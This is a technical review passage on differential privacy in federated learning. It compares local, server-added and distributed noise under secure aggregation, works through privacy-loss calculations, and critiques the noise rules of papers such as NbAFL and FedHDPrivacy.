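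Clients can subtract their own contributions from the average, so an honest client has less protection from other clients than from outsiders. The threat model in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) includes colluding clients who use their own updates and noise to isolate the noisy update of the only honest client. With c colluders among m equally weighted clients, an honest client's privacy loss is μ/√(m − c). Among 100 clients, ten colluders raise this loss only from 0.025 to 0.026, but 99 raise it to 0.25, the same as the loss to the server. A client that secretly leaves out its noise weakens the others' protection in the same way.

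### The hundred clients seen from outside

The sum of the hundred uploads contains noise of standard deviation √100 × 4 = 40. One client can change the sum by at most 1, so for a person whose data is on only one client, the privacy loss μ is 1/40 = 0.025 to outsiders and 0.25 to the server. Dividing the sum by a hundred changes neither figure, since it shrinks the client's influence and the noise equally. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 0.075 for outsiders and 0.93 for the server. After a hundred rounds, μ for outsiders grows to 0.25, the same as for the server after one round.

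*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the same rule in terms of ε. With equal noise and clipping, a local budget of ε for each of n participants becomes a central budget of about ε/√n, so the order of magnitude of a published ε can depend on how much the clients trust the server. The rule is approximate because ε at a fixed δ is not strictly proportional to μ. In this example, it gives 0.093, while the exact value is 0.075.

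The reduction shrinks if several clients hold the same person's data. In the worst case, all of that person's contributions point in the same direction, and k clients change the sum by k. The privacy loss to outsiders is then k/40, and the loss to the server is √k/4.

| Clients holding the person's data | μ to the server | μ to outsiders | Server's best guess right | Outsider's best guess right |
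|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% | 52% |
| 25 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 73% | 62% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 89% | 89% |

Averaging gives no protection to a person who is present identically at all hundred clients. Their data change the sum by up to 100, and 100/40 = 2.5, the same as in the server's view. Averaging weakens only what differs between uploads, and this person's contribution is the same in all of them. The server's best way to detect that contribution is to add the uploads together, so an outsider who receives only the sum can detect it just as well.

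If the person's hundred contributions were at right angles to one another, they would partly cancel and change the sum by only 10. The loss to outsiders would then be 0.25, while the server's figure would stay at 2.5. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, which an operator usually cannot rule out. Averaging also gives no extra protection to a patient with one record at each of a hundred hospitals, and the safe figure of μ = 5 applies to outsiders too.

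### Less noise in the model

Averaging also makes the model more accurate. In the example, each upload carries noise of standard deviation 4 on every parameter, but the average carries only 0.4. This reduction adds no privacy against the server, which holds the noisier original uploads, and the remaining noise still reduces the model's accuracy.

Suppose that the clients trusted the server and wanted μ = 0.25 against outsiders only. The server could then add noise of standard deviation 4 to the sum, or 0.04 to the average. With local noise, the standard deviation in the average is ten times as large, and the variance a hundred times. Outsiders learn less from the noisier average, but if μ = 0.25 against them was enough, the extra noise is needed only for protection from the server.

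Auddy and colleagues find the same factor in their error bounds. For a model with d parameters, the part of FedSGD's squared error that comes from privacy noise grows in proportion to

m · K · d² / (μ² · N²).

They compare this with the corresponding result for data held in one place, and attribute the extra factor of m to the requirement that each client's data be private from the server. They also prove a lower bound for any procedure that meets this requirement, assuming clients use fresh records in each round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a client with n_i records contributes at most as much information as about n_i²μ²/d records, or n_i if that is smaller. A hospital with 1,000 records that trains a model of 1,000 parameters at μ = 0.25 would count for about 60 records. Since the bound applies to every way of combining the uploads, no averaging rule can recover the rest. Secure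 aggregation can, because the server no longer sees each upload separately, as in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026).

Adding clients improves the model if each one adds n records, because N then equals mn and the privacy error falls as 1/(mn²). But if the same N records are split among more clients, the error rises with m. Auddy and colleagues divided 20,000 simulated records among growing numbers of clients, and FedAvg's error rose fastest. Part of that rise is unrelated to noise, because models fitted to small datasets have biases that averaging does not remove. They also trained neural networks, to which their bounds do not apply, on two standard image collections split among 100 to 1,000 clients at μ = 2. All four private methods they tested lost accuracy as the number of clients grew.

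### The "noise tolerance" proposal

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022), a master's thesis from National Taiwan University, relies on averaging to protect clients from the server itself. Gilbert worries that a malicious server could defeat secure aggregation by inventing fake clients, and proposes instead that each client add random noise, uniform between −α and α, to every weight of its trained model before uploading it. With enough clients the noise averages out almost to zero, so each client can add enough to spoil its own model without spoiling the shared one.

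Gilbert tested the idea on an image classifier with 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. At α = 0.1, a single client's noisy model did no better than chance, while the averaged model tolerated more noise as the number of clients grew. An attack that reconstructs training images from a client's update recovered most of a picture when there was no noise, but at α = 0.05 it failed even after 1,000 iterations. Gilbert concludes that secure aggregation is unnecessary.

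The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that this amount of noise stops the particular attacks tested. The thesis gives no ε for the uploads, and uniform noise is a poor basis for one. Suppose a weight would differ by 0.00001 between two versions of a client's data. With α = 0.05, about one draw in 10,000 gives a noisy weight that only one version could have produced, and the server can then identify the true version. In a network with 250,000 such weights, this would happen about 25 times per upload. Even at α = 0.5, the server would learn the answer with a probability of about 92 per cent. Gaussian noise with the same variance as uniform noise at α = 0.05 would give μ ≈ 0.17 for the same two versions, and the server would guess right only 53 per cent of the time. The scheme also has no clipping, so nothing limits how much the weights can differ between the two versions.

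A noisy model can lose all its accuracy and still fail to keep its training data private, contrary to what Gilbert presumes. In the hundred-client example, an update of norm 1 under noise of 4 per parameter is useless as a model, yet after a hundred rounds the server can tell nine times in ten whether the client took part. Noise averages out over rounds as well as over clients, and a client's successive models differ little near the end of training. Gilbert discounts this similarity because the reconstruction attack works best early, when updates are large, but an attack that pools many rounds would not have this limitation.

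The thesis states that its noise provides no privacy guarantee for the shared model, and it recommends adding differentially private training at each client. A client that does this has a guarantee against both the server and outsiders, which comes from the private training.

### Measured costs of local and central noise

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) is an early comparison of local and central noise under attack. In the local version, each participant ran DP-SGD for record-level protection. In the central version, a trusted server added the noise for participant-level protection.

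Their membership tests used four participants and an attacker who tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, a task where random guessing is right half the time. The results below are for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and for attackers who also manipulate the training.

| | No noise | Local noise, ε = 8.6 | Central noise, ε = 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 82% | 68% | 69% |
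| Attack by another participant | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Attack by the server | 91% | 53% | not tested |

Naseri and colleagues left out the server's attack under central noise because that design assumes a trusted server. Such a server would receive clipped updates without noise. Clipping alone lowered the attacking participant's success only from 75 to 74 per cent, so there is little reason to expect it to lower a server's success far below 91 per cent.

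In a test on handwritten digits with 2,400 participants and one attacker in each round, accuracy was about 90 per cent without protection. At ε = 3, it fell to 62 per cent with local noise and 78 per cent with central noise. Naseri and colleagues warn that equal values of ε do not mean equal privacy, because local noise protects a record and central noise protects a participant. This difference mattered when the attacker tried to infer a property of a participant's whole dataset, such as the race of the people in its photographs. Neither local noise at ε = 10.7 nor central noise at ε = 8.1 stopped that attack. With central noise at ε = 4.7, the model was only 57 per cent accurate at telling men from women.

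*Private Computation Space* (2026), which tests a federated system for agriculture, reports a wider gap in accuracy. On an image task scored from 0 to 1, federated training without noise scored about 0.85, close to training on pooled data. With central noise, the score levelled off at 0.71 from ε = 10 upwards, equal to the best model that any site could train alone. With local noise, the score was only 0.55 at ε = 100, below the worst single site's 0.58, so any site would have done better training alone. On a regression task, both kinds of noise could come close to the accuracy of pooled training, but local noise needed a much larger ε.

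In *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove minimum success rates for membership attacks on the uploads of clients that use local differential privacy. In their experiments, the noise needed to stop the attacks made the models considerably worse.

*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) covers a NIST challenge in which teams attacked federated models trained on genomic data. Training with DP-SGD at ε = 10 brought the attack close to chance but left the model largely useless. At ε = 200, the model was still 80 to 85 per cent accurate, and the attack's accuracy was about 28 per cent lower than against the unprotected model. Because that ε is so large, the only evidence of any protection is how this one attack performed.

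## Adding extra noise at the server after averaging

If averaging leaves too little noise to protect people from outsiders, the server can add more before it sends the model out. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early scheme for this, NbAFL ("noising before model aggregation"), whose noise rule later papers reuse. Each client adds noise to its model, and the server then adds an amount that depends on how many rounds the training lasts.

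### How NbAFL divides the noise

Wei and colleagues assume the server is honest and the adversaries are eavesdroppers who want to learn about one record at one client. Clients can switch channels from round to round, so an eavesdropper intercepts at most L of any client's uploads. The server broadcasts the aggregate to everyone, so the eavesdropper sees it in all T rounds.

Wei and colleagues write N for the number of clients and m for the number of records at the smallest one. Each client clips its whole model to norm C, although *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) later proved that clipping only the update works better. They take the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the clipped model, to be 2C/m. That figure is doubtful, but the rest of the derivation works the same way for any sensitivity.

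They use the older Gaussian formula, σ = cΔ/ε with c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), and multiply the noise by the number of exposures, which amounts to adding up the ε values. To cover L exposed uploads, a client adds noise of standard deviation

σ_client = cL · (2C/m) / ε.

When the server averages N uploads with equal weights, one record's influence shrinks by a factor of N and the clients' noise by only √N. The average therefore already carries noise of σ_client/√N. To cover T broadcasts, it needs

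σ_total = cT · (2C/(mN)) / ε.

The server supplies the missing variance, σ_total² − σ_client²/N. This gives the paper's Theorem 1:

σ_server = 2cC · √(T² − L²N) / (mNε) if T > L√N, and otherwise 0.

With 50 clients, 25 rounds and one exposed upload per client, L√N is about 7, which is less than T = 25, so the server must add noise. The root √(T² − L²N) is √575, or about 24, and the server supplies 92 per cent of the noise variance in each broadcast. If four uploads per client were exposed instead of one, each client would add four times as much noise, L√N would rise to 28, and the server would add nothing. If every upload is exposed, so that L = T, the clients' noise is enough for any number of clients, which agrees with the μ/√m result for outsiders. The server needs to add noise only because NbAFL's clients protect just a few of their uploads.

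Exact accounting narrows the gap because μ grows with the square root of the number of exposures. √L and √T therefore replace L and T, and the server needs to add noise only if T > LN. With 50 clients and one exposed upload each, only runs longer than 50 rounds need server noise, so a run of 25 rounds would need none.

The rule also treats uploads and broadcasts separately. If an eavesdropper intercepts one upload and the other 24 broadcasts, basic composition gives a combined privacy loss of 1.96ε, almost twice the budget.

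### What ε = 50 meant in the experiments

Wei and colleagues tested NbAFL on handwritten digits, using a small neural network, 50 clients and 25 rounds. They set δ to 0.01 and ε to 50, 60 or 100. The model improved as ε rose and as more clients joined. Each ε had a best number of rounds, because longer training requires more noise in every broadcast. Choosing 20 of the 50 clients at random each round could work better than using all of them.

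These results are now mainly of historical interest. An ε of 50 lets one record make an output about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely. The survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) objected that guarantees this weak would not prevent attacks, and noted that the model still lost a good deal of accuracy.

The nominal ε also differs from the actual privacy loss, because the older formula holds only for ε below 1. Suppose 2C/m is the right sensitivity and one upload per client is exposed. At a nominal ε of 50, the privacy loss to an eavesdropper with that upload is μ ≈ 16, or ε ≈ 166 at δ = 0.01, so the formula understates it. The loss from all 25 broadcasts together is only μ ≈ 3.2, or ε ≈ 12, which basic composition overstates.

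### One record can move a model by more than 2C/m

Wei and colleagues derive the sensitivity 2C/m using a step that is not valid in general. A client trains by seeking the model with the lowest average loss over its records. The derivation treats that model as the average of the models that would be best for each record separately. If this were true, replacing one of the m records would change only one of the m terms in the average, so the average would move by at most 2C/m.

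The step is valid for some problems, such as estimating a mean by least squares. It fails when the loss is absolute error, which the median minimizes. Suppose a client holds 1,001 numbers, of which 501 equal C and 500 equal −C. The median is C. If one of the 501 changes to −C, the median becomes −C, so a single record has moved the result by 2C, 1,001 times the supposed maximum.

Without further assumptions, clipping guarantees only a sensitivity of 2C, so NbAFL's noise is too small by a factor of m. If the 50 clients split the 60,000 training images equally, m would be 1,200 and the μ of 3.2 for the broadcasts would become about 3,900. Most records change a model far less than the worst case allows, so an attack might still fail, but the proof doesn't support any useful ε.

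Stronger assumptions would repair the proof. NbAFL's clients minimise their loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖w − w_old‖², for moving away from the previous shared model. If each record's loss is convex and its gradient has norm at most β, replacing one record changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2β/m, and the penalty limits the minimiser's movement to 2β/(λm). This bound could replace 2C/m in the noise rule if every client finds the exact minimiser. It would not cover the experiments, because neural-network losses are not convex. DP-SGD avoids the problem by clipping each record's gradient during training.

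*Comments on "Federated Learning with Differential Privacy"* (Talaei and Izadi, 2024) corrects a different error in NbAFL. It disputes the bound on how far the trained model's loss can lie from the best possible. In that proof, Wei and colleagues replace the squared gradient with a smaller quantity, which is invalid in an upper bound if its coefficient is positive, but valid when the penalty λ is large enough to make the coefficient negative. With a negative coefficient and little noise, the corrected bound eventually falls below zero, although the gap it bounds cannot be negative. Each bound therefore covers only one sign of the coefficient. Talaei and Izadi use the original sensitivity unchanged in their own calculation.

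*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (2024) also derives a client's sensitivity from clipping in this way. *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Social Network with Mobility* (2025) uses a sensitivity of the same form to set the noise that intermediate servers add to their groups' averages.

### Whom the server's noise protects

The logic of topping up is sound once the sensitivity is right. In the hundred-client example, the clients' noise has a standard deviation of 40 in the sum, which leaves an outsider's loss at μ = 2.5 for a person whose data lie behind every client. To bring it down to 1, the total noise must have a standard deviation of 100, the most that this person can change the sum. The server has to add

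√(100² − 40²) ≈ 91.7.

An outsider's best guess about whether the person is present is then right 69 per cent of the time instead of 89.

The server's own loss stays at 2.5. It holds the hundred uploads from before the extra noise, and it also knows the noise that it drew. Formally, let y be the set of uploads and z the server's noise, which is independent of everyone's data. For any two possible datasets x and x′,

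P(y, z | x) / P(y, z | x′) = P(y | x) / P(y | x′),

because the probability of z is the same on both sides and cancels. The server can therefore distinguish x from x′ exactly as well as before. Drawing the noise in a sealed device that hides z from the server would not help, because the server would still have y.

Server noise of 91.7 has very different effects on different observers:

| Observer | Data to be protected | μ without server noise | μ with server noise |
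|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A person at one client | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Outsider | A person at all hundred clients | 2.5 | 1 |
| 99 colluding clients | The remaining client | 0.25 | 0.011 |
| Server | A person at one client | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Server | A person at all hundred clients | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The server's noise hinders colluding clients the most, because they can subtract their own noise from the average but not the server's, unless the server tells them what it was. It does not protect an upload from an eavesdropper who intercepts it or an intruder who finds it in the server's logs, because both see the upload without that noise, as the server does.

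The drawback is that the noise on each parameter of the average rises from 0.4 to 1. If the server added all of this noise itself, the model would be equally accurate, but the clients would have no protection from the server.

*Federated Learning of Nonlinear Temporal Dynamics with Graph Attention-based Cross-Client Interpretability* (2026) treats the two guarantees separately. The clients add their own noise to protect themselves from the server. The paper also assumes a trusted server that adds noise to the gradients it sends back, so that a curious client cannot infer what another client contributed.

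### Unequal weights and a curious server

NbAFL's rule assumes that all clients count equally. Talaei and Izadi (2024), in *Enhancing Federated Learning with Adaptive Differential Privacy and Priority-Based Aggregation*, extend it to clients whose weights p_i reflect, for instance, the quality of their data or the reliability of their connection. In NbAFL's notation, the server must add noise if

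T > L · √(Σp_i²) / max p_i.

With equal weights, the right-hand side is L√N, as before, which gives a threshold of 10L for a hundred clients. Unequal weights lower it because the average contains more of one client's data and less of everyone else's noise. If one hospital has half the total weight and the other 99 clients share the rest, the threshold falls to 1.005L, so the server has to add noise in almost any run in which some uploads stay hidden.

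The scheme keeps the 2C/m step and changes the threat model. Talaei and Izadi call the server honest but curious and want to protect clients from it as well as from outsiders, though they describe privacy from outsiders as the main goal. The server sees all T uploads, so clients must set L = T to meet the full budget against it. The condition for server noise can then never hold, because √(Σp_i²) is never smaller than the largest p_i. Whenever the rule requires server noise, the clients have therefore added too little noise to meet the stated ε against the server. With L = 1 and T = 25, μ against the server is five times the value used to set the clients' noise.

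Setting the weights may also leak private information. Talaei and Izadi suggest that clients send the server extra information about how well their local models perform, so that it can set the weights. The noise rule covers the models and treats the weights as given, so the privacy guarantee does not cover this extra information.

### Noise that the model already contains

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Differentially Private Hyperdimensional Computing*, Jalil Piran, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that the server never needs to add noise, the opposite of NbAFL's conclusion. Their method, FedHDPrivacy, turns each record into a long list of D entries, each +1 or −1, and represents a class by the sum of its records' lists. Adding one record changes that sum by a vector of norm √D, so the first-round sensitivity follows directly, without the mistaken step in NbAFL.

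Each of K clients adds enough noise to protect its own upload with n records. Averaging divides the variance of this noise by K, but the variance needed to protect the average is smaller by about K². Jalil Piran and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records, which makes the requirement slightly stricter for the average because it covers more records. The variance present in the average, divided by the variance required, comes to

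K · ln(1.25n) / ln(1.25Kn).

They prove that this exceeds 1 for any K and n of at least 2. With eight clients and 100 records each, the average has 5.6 times the required variance.

NbAFL and FedHDPrivacy are consistent here. FedHDPrivacy's clients protect every upload because the server may be untrustworthy or someone may be eavesdropping. In NbAFL's terms, L = T, so its rule would also set the server's noise to zero.

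From the second round on, FedHDPrivacy makes an error of its own by counting old noise towards the noise each upload needs. Clients start from a shared model that contains noise from the previous round, and they add only enough fresh noise to make up the difference. But the server sent out that model and can subtract it from each upload, which leaves the client's change to the model plus the fresh noise. The old noise therefore does nothing to hide the new records.

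After 50 rounds, the fresh noise had 80 per cent of the required variance with five clients and 90 per cent with ten. The server's μ for a new record is therefore higher than intended, by about 12 per cent with five clients and 5 per cent with ten. The error shrinks with more clients because averaging leaves less old noise to count. The sensitivity is also too low in these rounds, because a misclassified record changes two class vectors. The client adds the record to the right class and subtracts it from the wrong one, which raises the sensitivity for the whole model from √D to at least √(2D).

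In the experiment, eight clients learned to classify drilled holes as normal, too narrow or too wide. Each client used a fresh tenth of its data in each of ten rounds, so the privacy loss for an individual record did not build up. At ε = 10, FedHDPrivacy was 70.7 per cent accurate, 16 percentage points better than the best competitor. But the competitors used other kinds of model, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy FedHDPrivacy's handling of noise saved.

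The paper sets its noise with the older formula, which is invalid at ε = 10. If a client has 100 to 10,000 records in a round, this noise gives a first-round μ of 2.3 to 3.2 for a record's upload. Averaging over eight clients reduces this to between 0.8 and 1.1 for outsiders.

### Forecasting infections with a trusted server

Some systems have a trusted server add all the noise for better accuracy, as *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (2026) explains. Trusting the server may be reasonable in some settings. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that the server often belongs to a well-known, long-lived organisation.

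In *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics*, Kerkouche, Zunker and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on COVID-19 cases in Germany. The 400 clients represent county health authorities, and a shared neural network predicts each county's cases seven days ahead. In each of 75 rounds, the server selects about 100 counties at random. Each selected county clips its update to a norm of at most 0.5 and uploads it without noise. The server then averages the updates and adds noise with standard deviation 0.5z/100, where z is the noise multiplier.

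The guarantee protects a county's entire dataset from anyone who sees only the shared models. Kerkouche and colleagues state that it does not protect the data from the server, which sees every update, and suggest that a trusted public health body run the server.

They repeated the training 15 times at each privacy level, for two separate months. In the results below, the error is the average percentage by which a forecast missed, and δ is 10⁻⁵. The outsider's chance of correctly guessing whether a county took part is calculated with the same approximation for randomly selected batches that reproduced Karatas and colleagues' figures.

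| ε | Noise multiplier z | Outsider's best guess right | Error, November 2020 | Error, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27.5 | 52% | 11,100% | 9,620% |
| 0.5 | 16.9 | 53% | 1,510% | 1,230% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 4.9 | 59% | 26% | 24% |
| No noise | 0 | no guarantee | 23% | 18% |

At ε = 2, the forecasts are close to those of the model without noise, and an outsider still learns little about whether a county took part. Kerkouche and colleagues consider this setting workable for their data but warn against applying it to other diseases or models without new tests.

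The practical benefit is less clear. A county that used its own average over the past seven days as the forecast would have had an error of 24.2 per cent in November 2020 and 20.0 per cent in March 2022, slightly lower than the private model's in both months, without sharing any data. Kerkouche and colleagues report this comparison and present their work as a study of how privacy affects accuracy, not as a better forecasting method. They also smoothed the case counts with a seven-day average before training, which favours this simple rule.

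Local noise would have reduced accuracy far more in this system. A county takes part in about 19 of the 75 rounds, and the server knows which ones, so random selection adds no privacy against the server. To limit the server to the same 59 per cent, each county would have to add noise of about 4.8 to every upload. The average of 100 uploads would then have noise of about 0.48 per parameter, compared with 0.024 when the trusted server adds it. That is 20 times as much, and 3.5 times the level that produced errors of around 10,000 per cent at ε = 0.3.

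When nobody trusts the server, Kerkouche and colleagues recommend adding secure aggregation. *SoK* (2026) surveys ways to combine cryptography with differential privacy. Either the clients or the servers can add the noise, and in both designs encryption hides the individual updates from the servers. This removes the obstacle that made server-side noise useless against the server itself, which was its access to each client's upload.

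## Keeping individual updates hidden so that the clients' noises add up

When the server sees each client's upload separately, each client's own noise must be enough to protect its upload. If the server sees only the sum of the uploads, the other clients' noise also helps protect each client, both from the server and from outsiders. A hundred clients can then jointly add as much noise as a trusted server would, with each adding only a small share. This approach, called distributed differential privacy, depends on secure aggregation to hide the individual uploads.

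### Adding numbers under masks

Most secure aggregation protocols with a single server use masks, which are random numbers that the clients agree on in advance and that add up to zero. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Suppose the modulus is 10 and three clients hold 3, 1 and 4. Their masks are 6, 9 and 5, which add up to 20, and 20 wraps around to zero. The clients add their masks and send 9, 0 and 9. Each client is equally likely to send any digit, whatever value it holds, so a single digit reveals nothing by itself. The server adds the three digits to get 18, which wraps around to 8, the correct sum.

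The masks hide the separate uploads but cancel exactly in the sum, which can still reveal something about one client, especially to an observer who knows most of the others' data. The clients therefore need to add noise that does not cancel, and this noise has to work with whole numbers in modular arithmetic.

Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out a complete procedure. Each client does the following:

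1. It clips its update to norm c and divides every entry by a small step size γ, so that one step becomes one whole unit.
2. It flips the signs of randomly chosen entries and applies a fixed rotation, which spreads the update's length evenly over all entries. Everyone knows the signs and the rotation.
3. It rounds each entry at random to a neighbouring whole number. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30 per cent and 42 otherwise, so the rounding is correct on average. If the rounded update is too long, the client rounds again.
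4. It adds a whole-number noise value to each entry, with a standard deviation of σ in the original units.
5. It reduces each entry modulo m and passes the result to secure aggregation.

The server receives the sum modulo m, treats numbers above m/2 as negative, undoes the rotation and the sign flips, and multiplies by γ. The result is the sum of the clipped updates and the clients' noise, with a small rounding error.

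### Why the noise has to be discrete

A client could instead add ordinary Gaussian noise and round afterwards. This would be safe with local noise, because each upload is already protected and rounding it is post-processing. That argument doesn't apply to distributed noise, where only the sum is well protected, because the sum of the rounded numbers can't be computed from the sum of the unrounded ones. Clients can avoid the problem by rounding first and then adding whole-number noise.

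Kairouz and colleagues use the discrete Gaussian, which gives each whole number x a probability proportional to exp(−x²/2s²), where s sets the width. An earlier scheme, cpSGD, used binomial noise, which has a limited range, so a few outputs are possible under only one of two neighbouring datasets and reveal which one was used. The discrete Gaussian has no such outputs, and its privacy losses combine over rounds in the same way as those of ordinary Gaussian noise.

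It has one inconvenience. The sum of two discrete Gaussians is not itself a discrete Gaussian, a fact that some earlier work overlooked. Kairouz and colleagues proved that the difference is tiny. If each has a variance of 3, no probability is off by more than about one part in a trillion. Their main theorem then bounds the loss for one client by roughly

c / (σ√n),

where n is the number of trustworthy clients. This is μ for the sum, although they write it as ε. Small corrections allow for the rounding and for the imperfect sum of the noises.

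The step size γ has to balance two errors. Large steps make the rounding coarse, while small steps shorten the range that the clock covers, and sums outside that range wrap around to a wrong value. Suppose that the model in the hundred-client example has about a million parameters, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 4, and the clock covers four standard deviations on either side. With 16 bits per parameter, the steps are about 0.0005 wide, and rounding lengthens a clipped update by 3 per cent, so the clients need 3 per cent more noise. With 12 bits, rounding would make the update four times as long. The clients would then need more noise, which would require a wider range and so even coarser steps, and no setting would reach the target.

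The rotation is also needed here. In the worst case, all hundred updates have their whole length in the same entry, which then adds up to 100, far past the clock's limit of 16. After the rotation, the same updates contribute about 0.1 to each entry.

### A noise of 0.4 instead of 4

In the hundred-client example, local noise with a standard deviation of 4 limits the server's μ to 0.25 for one client. Under secure aggregation, the noise in the sum has to reach 4, and a hundred independent shares do so if each has a standard deviation of

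4 / √100 = 0.4.

The noise in the average then falls from 0.4 to 0.04 per parameter, exactly what a trusted server would have added. If the clients keep their noise at 4, secure aggregation instead reduces the server's μ to 0.025, the same as an outsider's.

Both figures apply to a person whose data is held by only one client. The smaller noise gives less protection to people whose data is held by several clients, because each person's contributions add up in the sum.

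| Clients holding the person's data | μ to the server, local noise of 4 | μ to the server, shares of 0.4, only the sum visible | μ to the server, shares of 0.4, uploads exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 |

If the contributions all point the same way and only the sum is visible, the privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of clients that hold the person's data, rather than to its square root. Switching from local to distributed noise while keeping μ = 0.25 per client therefore doubles the worst-case privacy loss for someone with four devices.

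Kairouz and colleagues showed in 2021 that the method could match the accuracy of a trusted server, though their results are now mainly of historical interest. In one test, the server estimated the mean of random vectors held by clients. With 16 bits per entry, the error nearly matched that of ordinary Gaussian noise added centrally. They also trained three models, one on handwriting from 3,400 writers and two on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. With enough bits, the distributed noise again matched central noise. With 12 bits, the model that predicted a post's tags converged only at the weakest privacy level, ε = 15. In a larger test of next-word prediction, with 1,000 clients per round and 18 bits, distributed noise also performed as well as central noise.

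The ε values in the training experiments hold only for an observer who does not know which clients took part in each round. Kairouz and colleagues point out that the server normally does know, because it contacts the clients. In the handwriting test, each writer took part in about 44 of the 1,500 rounds. At ε = 3, the approximation used earlier for random batches implies noise of about 1.5 times the clipping limit. An outsider could then guess correctly about 67 per cent of the time whether a writer's data were included. For a server that knows the 44 rounds, μ is about 4.4, and its best guess is right about 99 per cent of the time. With secure aggregation, the server sees the same sums as an outsider but still knows who contributed to them.

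### Exposed uploads and colluding clients

Because each client adds only a small share of the noise, its upload is weakly protected if secrecy fails. A single upload with noise of 0.4 has μ = 2.5, so the server learns as much about a client in one round as it would in a hundred rounds with local noise. Kairouz and colleagues assume secure aggregation and do not analyze its security, so their guarantee depends on the security of the underlying protocol.

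Secrecy can also fail even if the cryptography holds. Colluding clients can subtract their own updates and noise from the sum, as they can with local noise, but here they can also help the server do this. With small shares, ten colluders among the hundred clients raise an honest client's privacy loss to the server only from 0.25 to 0.26, and fifty raise it to 0.35. Ninety raise it to 0.79, and ninety-nine to 2.5. The fake clients that worried Gilbert have the same effect, because a server that invents ninety-nine participants knows everything they sent. Clients that drop out before adding their noise also weaken the guarantee, though gradually.

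A designer can allow for collusion by assuming that at least t clients will stay honest and having each client add noise of 4/√t. Gu, Li and Xiong (2021), in *PRECAD*, point out that this increases the noise in the sum by a factor of √(n/t). If at least 50 of the hundred clients are honest, each adds 0.57 and the sum carries 5.7. If the designer can count on only one honest client, each must add 4, the same as with local noise. Nobody can observe t, so the operator has to assume it, just as it has to assume how many clients hold the same person's data.

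Sharing one draw of noise among all clients does not work, because a single curious client then knows all of it. Kairouz and colleagues criticise one such scheme, in which all clients generate the same noise from a common secret seed.

### Several local steps between uploads

The hundred-client example protects a whole client. Each client clips its finished update, so it can train for any number of steps first. Hospitals and banks usually want to protect individual records, so they train with DP-SGD, which adds noise at every step. If the clients upload after each step, the analysis is simple because one record changes the sum by at most C, and the clients' combined noise masks that change. But uploading after every step requires far more communication, which federated averaging was designed to avoid.

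Heikkilä (2024), in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, offers an analysis for clients that take several steps and upload once. Let N clients each take S steps, with noise of standard deviation σ per step. Heikkilä imagines that the clients release a sum after each step. Each of these sums would cost C/(σ√N), and together they would cost

μ = √S · C / (σ√N).

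The clients release only the grand total over all steps. Anyone with the S separate sums could add them up to get this total, so by post-processing, releasing it should cause no more privacy loss than releasing the separate sums. The noise each client needs for a given privacy loss would then fall as 1/√N, as it does when clients upload after every step.

The analysis assumes that the aggregator is ideal, the server follows the protocol and the clients are honest, though Heikkilä notes that extra noise can compensate for curious clients. It also assumes that no record belongs to two clients. The basic version requires all clients to use the same number of steps, learning rate and clipping limit, but an appendix relaxes these requirements.

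The proof also assumes that the local model a client holds between steps is side information that does not affect privacy. This assumption is harder to meet because the model depends on the protected record, and until the upload only the client's own noise hides that dependence. A small example shows how this can break the guarantee.

Suppose the model is a single number that starts at zero. Ninety-nine clients contribute only noise. The hundredth has 50 ordinary records, each of which pushes the model back towards zero with a gradient of size 1 whenever it moves away. It may also have one extra record, which always pushes the model down with a gradient of size 1. Each client takes two steps and adds noise of 0.4 at each. The ordinary records have no effect at the first step, so the model moves down more than 99 per cent of the time with the extra record and half the time without it. At the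 second step, all 50 ordinary records push the model back the other way. Their combined push of 50 is far larger than the total noise of 5.7, so the published sum reveals which way the model first moved.

An observer who guesses that the extra record is present whenever the model first moved down is right about 75 per cent of the time. Heikkilä's formula gives μ = 0.35, which would limit any observer to 57 per cent. The theorem therefore does not hold in general for more than one local step. Each client keeps the weaker guarantee that its own noise provides, √S · C/σ, or about 3.5 here. Auddy and colleagues assumed a strongly convex and smooth loss because they faced a similar difficulty with FedAvg.

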